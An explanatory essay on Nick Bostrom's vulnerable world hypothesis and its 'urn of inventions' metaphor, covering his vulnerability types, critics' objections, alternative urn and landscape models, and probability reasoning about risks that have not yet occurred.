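# Black-ball technologies: can the dangers of undiscovered ideas be assessed?

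## What is the urn of inventions, and what is a black ball?

The urn of inventions is a metaphor for technological progress that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 working paper published in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019. It compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Each ball stands for an idea, discovery or invention, and nobody knows its colour before it comes out. White balls are beneficial, and grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilization that invents it.

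Most of the balls drawn so far have been white. Over the last ten thousand years the human population has grown about a thousandfold, and in the last two centuries income per head, living standards and life expectancy have risen. No black ball has appeared yet, but Bostrom thinks humanity has "just been lucky" rather than prudent. People cannot return a ball to the urn, because they cannot un-invent what they have invented. He reasons that if the urn holds a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually pull it out.

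A black ball has to destroy the civilization that invents it, so the definition is narrower than "a very destructive technology". European ships and weapons ruined many indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia, and the better tools of *Homo sapiens* probably helped wipe out the Neanderthals, but in both cases outsiders had invented the technology. Bostrom finds no example of a human civilization destroyed by its own inventions. The nearest cases he mentions are local populations such as the Easter Islanders, who, on one well-known account, cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. He also points to biology, where an adaptation that helps a species at first, such as specialization for a narrow niche, may later lead to its extinction.

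Because the definition includes the words "by default", a technology can count as black even if some conceivable society could live with it safely. The classification depends on what would happen if a society like the present one took no extraordinary measures.

### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

Bostrom illustrates the idea with an altered history. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the hope of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. Later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. In Bostrom's altered history, a battery,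 a metal object and two sheets of glass are enough.

Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret but had no good way to do it. He could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining the danger, and explaining it would spread the knowledge. Suppose he and Albert Einstein convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. The government would have to shut university departments without saying why. The dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Employees would leak the secret, spies would carry it abroad, and scientists in other countries would make the discovery themselves.

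The government could try to ban the ingredients instead, but no civilization can do without metal, shards of glass would remain scattered across the landscape, and some people would hide their batteries. Sooner or later, extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see what would happen would get the materials. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed, the survivors live without glass or electricity, and the authorities enforce the ban with constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. Even then, the knowledge would survive or a later civilization would rediscover it.

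Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one. Treaties and other efforts against proliferation are part of the reason, but they could work because fissile material is scarce, which is due to physics rather than policy. Nobody knew this in 1933. For this one invention, "luck" therefore has a fairly clear meaning, which is that the facts could have gone either way as far as anyone knew at the time.

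Calling the whole history of invention lucky is a bigger step. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply in the same journal, the astronomer Milan Ćirković observes that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science, and that an urn is better suited to philosophical thought experiments than to models of the real world. Someone who escapes a danger is lucky only if the danger had a real chance of striking, and the dispute is over whether undiscovered technologies carry such a chance. The thought experiment gives no estimate of how many black balls the urn contains, though it makes them easy to imagine.

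### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom first states his hypothesis loosely: the urn contains at least one black ball. His exact version is longer. If technological development continues, civilization will at some point acquire "a set of capabilities" that make its own devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits" what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is a rough description of the present world, and it has three features:

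- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially where states see vital security interests at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

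The term resembles "anarchy" in international relations theory, which means the lack of a government above states. Bostrom's meaning is wider because it also includes disorder within states. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. That failure is tolerable while a murderer can kill only a few people, but it would not be if the same person could kill millions.

Bostrom also defines "devastation", as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is roughly 1.2 billion people. Bostrom notes that this is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The economic threshold is also far outside experience. The Great Depression cut world output by at most about 15 per cent, by the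 estimates he cites, and most of that loss was recovered within a few years.

These are terrible events, but humanity would survive them. Bostrom sets the threshold there because he wants to know when a danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in policing and world order, and he thinks that point comes well before extinction. He also defines a stricter variant, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis (x-VWH), in which the default outcome at some level of technology is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanent damage to its future potential. Evidence for the ordinary hypothesis is therefore not necessarily evidence for the stricter one.

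The loose and exact versions differ in three ways besides precision. A ball in an urn has its colour before anyone draws it, but in the exact version, whether a technology is black depends partly on the society that receives it. The same device could be black where institutions are weak but grey where they are strong. The phrase "a set of capabilities" also covers several inventions that are harmless individually but ruinous together, which a single ball represents badly. Finally, an urn could hold a black ball that nobody ever draws, whereas the exact hypothesis requires that continued development would eventually produce the dangerous capabilities.

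Vulnerability can also end. In the "easy nukes" story, the dangerous period begins with Szilard's discovery and ends if people later find an affordable way to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if they lose the ability to produce them. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. It may still escape catastrophe by changing its institutions, so Bostrom insists that his hypothesis does not mean civilization is doomed.

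### What counts as a technology

Bostrom uses "technology" in its broadest sense, which covers machines, scientific ideas, institutional designs, ways of organizing people, ideologies, concepts and memes. One of his speculative examples is an economic mechanism, built on cryptography, that would let criminal enterprises grow far larger or do far more damage than they do now, even without a new weapon. The hypothesis excludes natural hazards, so an asteroid on course for Earth is not a ball in the urn, though a method of deflecting it would be.

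This breadth makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, since every political doctrine and form of organization now counts as a possible black ball. It also makes past draws harder to list, because no office records ideologies the way patent offices record devices, and historians would disagree about where one idea ends and the next begins.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by the route from discovery to disaster.

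A Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes") arises when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilization with it. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small atomic bomb, but civilization probably would not survive if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions.

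In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), powerful actors, usually states, have the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them. The Cold War might have created this vulnerability if missile submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect, so that the side that struck first could expect to escape retaliation.

In a Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming"), a great many actors each gain from some slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, in which ordinary driving and heating would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius.

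A Type-0 vulnerability ("surprising strangelets") is a hidden risk that causes disaster by accident. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that destroys the Earth by starting to convert ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible, and Bostrom uses it only as an illustration.

Type-0 fits the exact hypothesis awkwardly. By definition, the people in charge of a Type-0 technology would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they would wrongly expect the benefits to outweigh the harms. Better policing and stronger global institutions would not obviously save them, since they lack knowledge.

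The Type-1 argument depends on how many people no punishment would deter. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. If each of them could destroy a city, civilization could not endure. If a single user of a technology could destroy civilization, a far smaller number would be enough. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of using such a technology, the probability that at least one of eight billion people would do so is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8×10⁹), or about 99.97 per cent. The calculation assumes that the technology exists and that everyone can get it, which are the hard things to know.

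### Credences, priors and unknown unknowns

Arguments about the urn use a few terms from probability theory. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone who thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is as likely to be true as false has a credence of 0.5 in it. Masrani objects in *The Credence Assumption* that nothing in the laws of physics requires anyone to represent uncertainty with a single number.

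For those who use credences, believing the hypothesis is different from believing that catastrophe will happen. The hypothesis amounts to the claim that the probability of devastation is close to 1 if technological development continues and the semi-anarchic condition persists. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in the hypothesis and sees a 0.5 chance that development continues and the semi-anarchic condition lasts long enough for the danger to arrive. If the two judgments are independent, that person should put the probability of devastation by this route at about 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent.

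A prior is the credence a person holds before taking some piece of evidence into account. Bostrom uses one to estimate how much good it would do to halve the apocalyptic residual. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilization with a future Type-1 technology. Bostrom proposes a prior for this number that is roughly uniform "in log space", so a number between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. He concludes that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

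A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A residual of 8,000 covers log₁₀ 8,000, or about 3.9, tenfold steps. Halving it to 4,000 removes log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a step, which reduces the risk by 0.3/3.9, or just under 8 per cent. With a prior uniform over the plain numbers, so that a requirement of 7,000 people is as likely as a requirement of 7, halving the residual would halve the risk. The estimated reduction therefore differs more than sixfold between the two priors, and no data about future technologies exist to settle which to use.

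Expected value is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a line of research has a 999 in 1,000 chance of a benefit worth 1 unit and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss worth 2,000 units, its expected value is 0.999 − 2, or about −1. The research would almost certainly turn out well, but a person who goes by expected value would still refuse it. Much of the worry about black balls is likewise about a small chance of a loss large enough to outweigh a likely benefit.

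The kind of ignorance behind a probability also matters. A casino faces known risks because it can list every result of a roulette wheel and knows how often each comes up. The Manhattan Project scientists faced an uncertain probability in 1942, when Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could name the disaster, but they had no frequencies to consult, so they had to calculate whether it could happen. An unknown unknown is a possibility nobody has thought of, so nobody tries to calculate it.

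The 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo came close to that last condition. As Bostrom recounts, the designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but the other contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Their predicted range had assumed that their model of the bomb was correct.

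In the urn metaphor, the share of the remaining balls that are black is an uncertain probability, and the technology that any particular black ball represents may be an unknown unknown.

### What Bostrom asserts, and what his critics answer

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and says his main aim is to supply concepts for thinking about humanity's situation. He adds that, given the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be "at all confident" that the hypothesis is false. Bostrom and van der Merwe take the same position in *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter 2021 version for general readers.

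The second half of that position is stronger than it first looks, because Bostrom's wording seems to rule out even a credence of 0.1 in the hypothesis. He names no figure, but a person with that credence is 90 per cent sure that the hypothesis is false, which most people would call confident. A critic can therefore accept that black balls are possible and still disagree with him, by holding that the evidence supports a low number or no number at all.

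Popular accounts have often stated the claim more strongly. The organizers' summary of Bostrom's 2019 TED conversation, *How civilization could destroy itself*, describes humanity as already "on its way to creating" a black ball. Other readers have focused on the politics rather than the hypothesis. In a 2018 response also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson described the paper as part of Bostrom's long-running search for future problems that more governance could help solve.

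The policy reading caused a dispute over *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok's 2022 essay defending political liberty and fast technological progress. Tabarrok attributed to Bostrom the view that even a small credence in the hypothesis would require the surveillance of everyone on Earth. Commenters replied that Bostrom does not say this, and Tabarrok conceded that some of his wording had been loose. Bostrom writes that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Other considerations may outweigh it. Applying his rule also requires an estimate of that probability, which the urn metaphor does not provide.

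This gap leads to two objections. The first is that no statistics can test the hypothesis. Tabarrok points out that sampling could settle the matter only if someone drew a black ball or emptied the urn. A long series of harmless draws doesn't show what color the remaining balls are, and a fatal draw would come too late to be useful as data.

The second objection is that people could use an untestable hypothesis to justify almost any policy, including policies that contradict one another. If the possible loss is large enough, even a slight belief in the hypothesis seems to outweigh any ordinary drawback of acting on it, and if nobody can describe the danger, nothing limits the measures taken against it. Critics compare this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff persuades someone to hand a wallet to a stranger. They argue that the same reasoning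 could justify worldwide surveillance or a ban on research.

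## Does invention work like drawing balls from an urn?

Probability textbooks use urns because they are simple. The contents change only when someone takes a ball out, and the colour of one ball has no effect on the others. One person draws at a time, without seeing the colour beforehand, and everyone agrees on what counts as a ball. Invention departs from all five assumptions. Bostrom concedes in a note that the metaphor has "important limitations", and he amends it later in his paper. Some departures weaken his claim that continued research must eventually reach a black ball if there is one, while others make the danger greater than it would be with a simple urn.

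### Contents that grow

In the simple urn, every ball is there from the start, but real inventions often become possible only because of earlier ones. Some mathematical models of innovation allow for this. *Taylor's law in innovation processes* (2020) describes one called the urn model with triggering. The urn starts with a few balls of different colours. At each step someone draws a ball at random, records its colour, puts it back and adds more balls of that colour. If the colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls in colours not yet in the urn. Colour here distinguishes one idea from another and does not indicate danger.

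Drawing a new colour removes it from the stock of unseen colours and adds ν + 1 others, so the stock grows by ν. With ν = 2, an urn that starts with 10 unseen colours has 210 after 100 new colours have been drawn. Such an urn never empties, so nobody can show that it is safe by drawing every ball. A harmless discovery could also add a black ball to an urn that had none.

The colours that a discovery adds stand for the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for everything one step beyond what already exists. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017), a review of these models, concludes that nobody knows what this space looks like or which tools could map it.

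### Colours that change

A ball in the simple urn also has a permanent colour. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) discusses "recipes for ruin", which are simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures. He now thinks that whether such recipes exist depends partly on contingent facts, and not only on the laws of physics and a civilization's existing technology, as he once believed. For instance, whether a particular virus causes a pandemic depends on how well its hosts' immune systems can make antibodies against it, and those immune systems are partly the result of evolutionary accidents.

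Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, they can set the sand alight. Burning magnesium is hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the planet. The same spark would do little harm on an ordinary beach on Earth, although the laws of physics are the same. The planet is imaginary, so it is not evidence that Earth has a similar weakness, but the example shows that an invention's colour can depend on its physical surroundings as well as on a society's institutions.

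A ball's colour can darken long after it is drawn, because the danger of a technology depends partly on what else has been invented. Nielsen reports that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought a crude bomb would be simple to build for anyone who already had enough plutonium. That is tolerable because plutonium is scarce. If someone found an easy way to produce it, a design that physicists had known about for decades would become much more dangerous.

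### Textures, strings and a crowd of hands

Bostrom modifies the urn metaphor to allow for differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The policy makes no sense if nobody can tell anything about a ball's colour before drawing it, so he proposes that the balls have different textures that correlate with their colours. Research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, would feel rough, suggesting danger, because it could make weapons material cheaper to produce. The metaphor doesn't establish how reliable such clues are in practice.

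Bostrom adds strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one drags others along. *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) describes a similar variant of the triggering models, in which each new colour brings in a group of related colours. Bostrom's urn is also "highly tubular", since some technologies have to come out before others, and no society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors who reach in together, hoping for "gold and glory, and citations".

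The textures are less useful as warnings because strings connect some of the balls and many groups are drawing them. A laboratory that avoids a rough ball may still drag it out by pulling on a smooth one. Suppose also that 100 laboratories independently examine the same suspicious ball, and each has only a 5 per cent chance of deciding to draw it. The probability that at least one draws it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. Bostrom and others call this the "unilateralist's curse" when the groups share the same goals and differ only in judgment. Bostrom thinks restraint by one group is still useful because it can delay the discovery. Even a month's delay could matter if the technology creates a serious risk every month until defences are ready.

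Some researchers may deliberately look for dangerous technologies. Nielsen argues that dangerous weapons usually come from people who use their understanding to direct a search, which the model of drawing balls blindly from an urn leaves out. He gives the example of searching for a dangerous arrangement of water molecules, though he thinks one is unlikely to exist. A random search would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements in billions of years, but a person who understood water deeply could look directly for a dangerous one. Signs of danger that warn a careful scientist could also guide a malicious one.

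### How many balls is nuclear fission?

The urn metaphor doesn't specify what counts as one ball. Nuclear fission could be one ball, or it could be fifty if we separately count the idea of a chain reaction, the discovery that uranium nuclei split, the first reactor, each method of enriching uranium, the production of plutonium and each problem in designing a bomb.

Any estimate of the risk per draw depends on how finely its author divides technology into inventions. If a historian lists 5,000 inventions and a colleague splits each of them into ten, the colleague has to divide the risk per ball by about ten to describe the same world. This applies to the "~1 in 500 million" that Tabarrok gives as a reasonable upper bound on the ratio of black balls to white ones.

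Bostrom's exact hypothesis mostly avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how many inventions produce the danger. The problem arises again when people use the urn to calculate.

### Does continued drawing have to reach a black ball?

If the urn holds a fixed, finite number of balls and one of them is black, people who never stop drawing will eventually draw it. But with a billion balls and 1,000 random draws a year, this would take about 500,000 years on average.

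A more common argument is that any constant risk, however small, becomes a near certainty if taken often enough. If each draw has a 0.1 per cent chance of being black, the chance of survival falls below one half after 693 draws and to about 0.7 per cent (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) after 5,000.

The result changes if later draws are safer. Suppose that draw number k has a risk of 1/(k+1)², so the first three draws have risks of 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The chance of surviving the first n draws is then (n + 2) / (2(n + 1)), which falls toward one half but never below it. A civilization that went on inventing forever would have an even chance of never drawing a black ball.

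If the risk of each draw falls too slowly, the chance of surviving all the draws still shrinks towards zero as their number grows. For example, if the risk of draw k is 1/(k + 1), the first three draws have risks of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the chance of surviving n draws is 1/(n + 1).

| Risk of draw k | Survival after 10 draws | Survival after 5,000 draws | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.7% | 0 |
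| 1/(k+1) | 9.1% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 1/(k+1)² | 54.5% | 50.0% | 50% |

As long as no single draw is certain to be fatal, survival for ever is possible only if the risks of all the draws add up to a finite total. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) derives the same condition for extinction and comparable catastrophes, using a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, instead of separate draws. If X is the total area under the hazard-rate curve from now on, the probability of surviving for ever is e⁻ˣ. This is above zero only if X is finite, which roughly means that the world must eventually keep getting safer.

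Counting the balls differently does not change whether catastrophe is inevitable. In one version of the model, every proportional increase in the level of technology, such as a doubling, carries the same risk. An analyst who counts each doubling as one ball finds a constant risk per draw. Another, who counts equal steps in the level of technology, finds that the risk of the kth draw falls roughly as 1/k. They disagree about whether individual inventions are getting safer, but both find that the chance of survival tends to zero.

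Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why the hazard might fall fast enough. As a society becomes richer, it values extra consumption less and its future more, so it will give up more consumption for safety. The hazard may then rise at first and fall later. This argument assumes that governments make the trade well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer no reason to expect the hazard to decline without such a policy response.

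Bostrom's claim that people "will eventually reach" a black ball is true if the urn is finite and they keep emptying it. If the urn keeps growing, whether they reach one depends on how the risk changes over time. Anyone who accepts his hypothesis as he states it therefore needs separate reasons to expect the dangerous capabilities to arrive.

### Antidotes

Tabarrok argues that drawing more balls can make the world safer. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability can close when people find an affordable protection. Tabarrok reasons that if the protection comes first, the vulnerability never opens, and the ball that would have been black comes out another colour. For example, an engineered disease is less dangerous in a world that already has very good vaccines, protective equipment or stronger human immune systems. Wealth can also protect people by making safety measures affordable.

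He assumes every black ball has at least one antidote of its own. He also assumes that a civilization with all possible technologies would be safe, so only certain orders of discovery are dangerous. Under these assumptions, he recommends drawing widely, with many people drawing at once.

In a small example, an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and one antidote to it. Civilization survives if the antidote comes out before the black ball or together with it. If people draw one ball at a time, the two are equally likely to come first, so the chance of survival is 1/2. If they draw in pairs, the black ball's partner is equally likely to be any of the other nine balls, so there is a 1/9 chance that the antidote comes out with it. In the other 8/9 of cases, the antidote comes first half the time, which brings the chance of survival to 1/9 + 4/9, or 5/9. If they draw all ten balls together,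 survival is certain.

The benefit of drawing several balls at once depends on how large a share of the urn people take each time. With 1,000 balls, drawing in pairs raises the chance of survival only from 50 per cent to 50.05 per cent, and drawing 100 at a time raises it to 55 per cent. The number of dangers matters even more. If the urn has ten black balls, each with its own antidote, and people draw singly at random, the chance that every antidote is drawn before its black ball is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent.

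Tabarrok also uses an urn with two balls, one black and one its antidote, to argue against giving up invention. A society that never draws lasts until a natural disaster ends it, say after N centuries. A society that draws both balls, one after the other, has an even chance of being destroyed or surviving with advanced technology. If each century of survival is worth 1, the second society has an expected value of 1/2 per century, which adds up to more than N after 2N centuries. The argument works only if the surviving society stays safe for that long.

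One commenter replied that a protective technology has to be deployed as well as discovered. It may have to work everywhere all the time, whereas a dangerous technology may need to be used only once, in one place. In Tabarrok's own example, technology for reshaping planets might endanger everyone on Earth until people also live on other planets. The commenter pointed out that even if people discovered how to reshape planets and how to settle them on the same day, someone could ruin the Earth before anyone had built a settlement that could survive without it. The commenter allowed that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which favours protection. But the only defence against some technologies might be to prevent their discovery or use.

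Tabarrok answered that the outcome depends on relative costs. He suggested that if infecting a person costs an attacker $5, the antidote might have to be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. He added that his premise holds if "antidote" means a technology powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball when both appear together.

It does hold under that definition, but the disagreement is then about whether every black ball has such an antidote. Unit prices are also an incomplete comparison, because an infection, unlike a vaccine, spreads by itself. The attacker might pay for a handful of infections, while the defenders would have to buy and deliver billions of doses.

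### Does it help to draw faster?

The deployment reply matters most for Tabarrok's argument about speed. If a black ball arrives in 10 years and its antidote in 30, the world is vulnerable for 20 years. Doubling the pace of all research moves those dates to 5 and 15 years, which cuts the vulnerable period to 10 years. If the chance of catastrophe during that period is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from about 82 to about 90 per cent.

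Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar conclusion for what they call state risk, the danger that comes from having a certain level of technology. A society that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous level. One that stops inventing still faces the risk from its existing technologies, whereas anyone who stops drawing from the simple urn is safe. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the society has only a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting 5,000 years, by the same arithmetic as for 5,000 draws.

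Bostrom's urn is closer to transition risk, where the danger comes from introducing something new. If researchers double their pace, the risk per year is multiplied by 2^ζ, where ζ describes how strongly risk responds to speed and isn't specified by the urn metaphor. They make the same discoveries in half the time, so the cumulative risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, the risk of each draw doesn't depend on the pace, so the cumulative risk stays the same. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the pace cuts the cumulative risk by about 29 per cent, and if ζ is 1.5, it raises it by about 41 per cent.

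An earlier economic model has ζ equal to 1. In *Life and Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones described a "Russian roulette" theory of growth, in which nearly all new ideas are beneficial but a few cause substantial loss of life. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that in this model it can be best to stop at some level of technology, though how fast society gets there does not affect the risk. In a 2025 version of their paper, they object that work on the trade-off between growth and safety often treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

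These results favour Tabarrok, but the result for state risk assumes that everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which shrinks as 1/(1+t)² however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1+t)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of surviving for ever is e⁻², or about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1+t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of surviving for ever is zero. Laws, vaccine factories and habits of caution could all lag behind research, so speeding up research in general could either raise or lower the risk.

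### A landscape instead of an urn

Adding textures, strings, a tubular shape and changing colours removes most of the simplicity that made the urn attractive. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* instead models invention as a search. It starts with a standard probability problem in which a gambler with a limited number of coins faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler can stay with a machine that pays 2 to 1 slightly more than half the time, or spend coins looking for one that pays 50 to 1 a quarter of the time. The best strategy is so hard to work out that, during the Second World War, Allied analysts suggested giving the problem to the enemy to waste their time.

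The gambler risks only a poor return, so Manheim turns to a robot exploring a landscape that has scattered rewards and may also have fatal traps. The robot represents civilization, and a trap is a black ball. Unlike a hand in an urn, the robot chooses a direction, though it may have to cross one area to reach another. It can also avoid places that look dangerous, which is how Manheim interprets differential technological development. But a robot that is too cautious misses the rewards, and the landscape model is no better than the urn for estimating how many traps there are.

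The robot can also change the ground it walks on, for instance by digging until a slope collapses. Manheim uses this to describe how white and grey balls may pile up until civilization depends on too many of them at once, a danger the urn metaphor obscures. If a system needs all of its parts, and each part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ). With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, that is about 63 per cent. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

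A shortage of car paint is far less serious than the collapse of civilization, so Manheim's larger hypothesis needs several further assumptions. New technologies must keep favouring efficiency over sturdiness in at least one critical system, failures must remain hard to foresee, and one failure must be able to set off others. He accepts that computer networks are a counterexample so far, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. But if his assumptions hold for food, transport or communications, civilization could collapse even if no single technology was a black ball.

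## What does a long run of harmless inventions show?

Tabarrok calls the vulnerable world hypothesis "undecidable via statistical analysis" until someone draws a black ball or empties the urn. He is right that nothing else could settle it completely, because even if 999,999 balls in a million are harmless, the last may still be black.

Harmless draws may still be evidence. The Goldbach conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a similar case. Checking individual numbers could refute it by turning up an exception, but can't prove it. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, note that the conjecture holds for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and that each success presumably makes it more plausible.

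Suppose someone knows that an urn of 1,000 balls contains either no black balls or ten, and considers the two equally likely. They draw 100 balls and all are harmless. This result was certain if there were no black balls, but had a 35 per cent chance if there were ten. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, their credence in black balls should fall from 50 per cent to 0.35/1.35, or about 26 per cent.

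Now suppose the urn contains either no black balls or one among a million balls. Even with the black ball present, the chance of a hundred harmless draws is 99.99 per cent, so the credence stays almost exactly at 50 per cent. Although a clean record is strong evidence against an urn with many black balls, it is very weak evidence against one with few.

### The rule of three

Statisticians often have to judge the chance of something that has never happened. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) mentions surgeons with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality. A common shortcut is the "rule of three": after n independent trials without the event, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995)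 recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, provided that n is above 30.

The rule follows from the chance of n harmless draws, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each draw has a risk p of being black. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Nobody has an agreed list of inventions, so 1,000 is only a round number for illustration. It gives a bound of 0.3 per cent per draw.

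If the risk were higher than that, a record this clean would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. This is only an upper limit, and very different risks below it fit the record. If the risk is 0.1 per cent per draw, the chance of 1,000 harmless draws is 37 per cent. If it is one in a million, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Yet the chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 draws would be 63 per cent in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second.

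An analyst who mistook the 0.3 per cent bound for an estimate of the risk per draw would calculate a 95 per cent chance of a black ball in another 1,000 draws, even though the record contains no disasters.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several of these bounds gives an even more pessimistic result. Suppose the 1,000 inventions belong to ten fields with 100 in each. An analyst who treats the fields separately gets a bound of 3 per cent per invention, and so a 26 per cent chance of at least one black ball among ten new inventions, one from each field. If the analyst pools the fields, the figure for the same ten inventions is 3 per cent.

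A cautious estimate of one probability can also make another danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives a high upper bound on the rate of false positives, which would put the chance that she was ill below 2 per cent. Winkler and colleagues chose a prior based on what medical experts told them about the test and arrived at 5.3 per cent. They recommend being "candid" rather than "conservative", by using everything known about the risk and reporting the full range of uncertainty.

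### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a method for calculating a probability instead of a bound. Applied to the urn, it assumes that before any draws, every possible share of black balls, from none to all, is equally likely. After n harmless draws, the probability that the next one is also harmless is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 harmless draws, the chance that the next ball is black is therefore 1 in 1,002.

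The rule is less reassuring over a longer period. Under Laplace's assumption, the chance that the first n draws are all harmless is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of 2,000 harmless draws is 1/2,001, and the chance of 1,000 is 1/1,001. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that a run of 1,000 will continue for another 1,000, which is 1,001/2,001, or almost exactly 50 per cent. The rule gives any long run about an even chance of doubling in length and no chance of lasting for ever.

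Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. Later writers ridiculed him for this, but Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that they usually left out his next sentence, where he added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates days and seasons. The rule measures only what someone could learn from repetition if they knew nothing else.

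The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan therefore called its probabilities "merely minima", which other knowledge could raise. That is reasonable for the sunrise, because astronomy gives reasons to expect it. With inventions, other knowledge can raise or lower the probability. A physicist may show that a proposed experiment is harmless, while a biologist may know of an untried way to make a disease deadlier.

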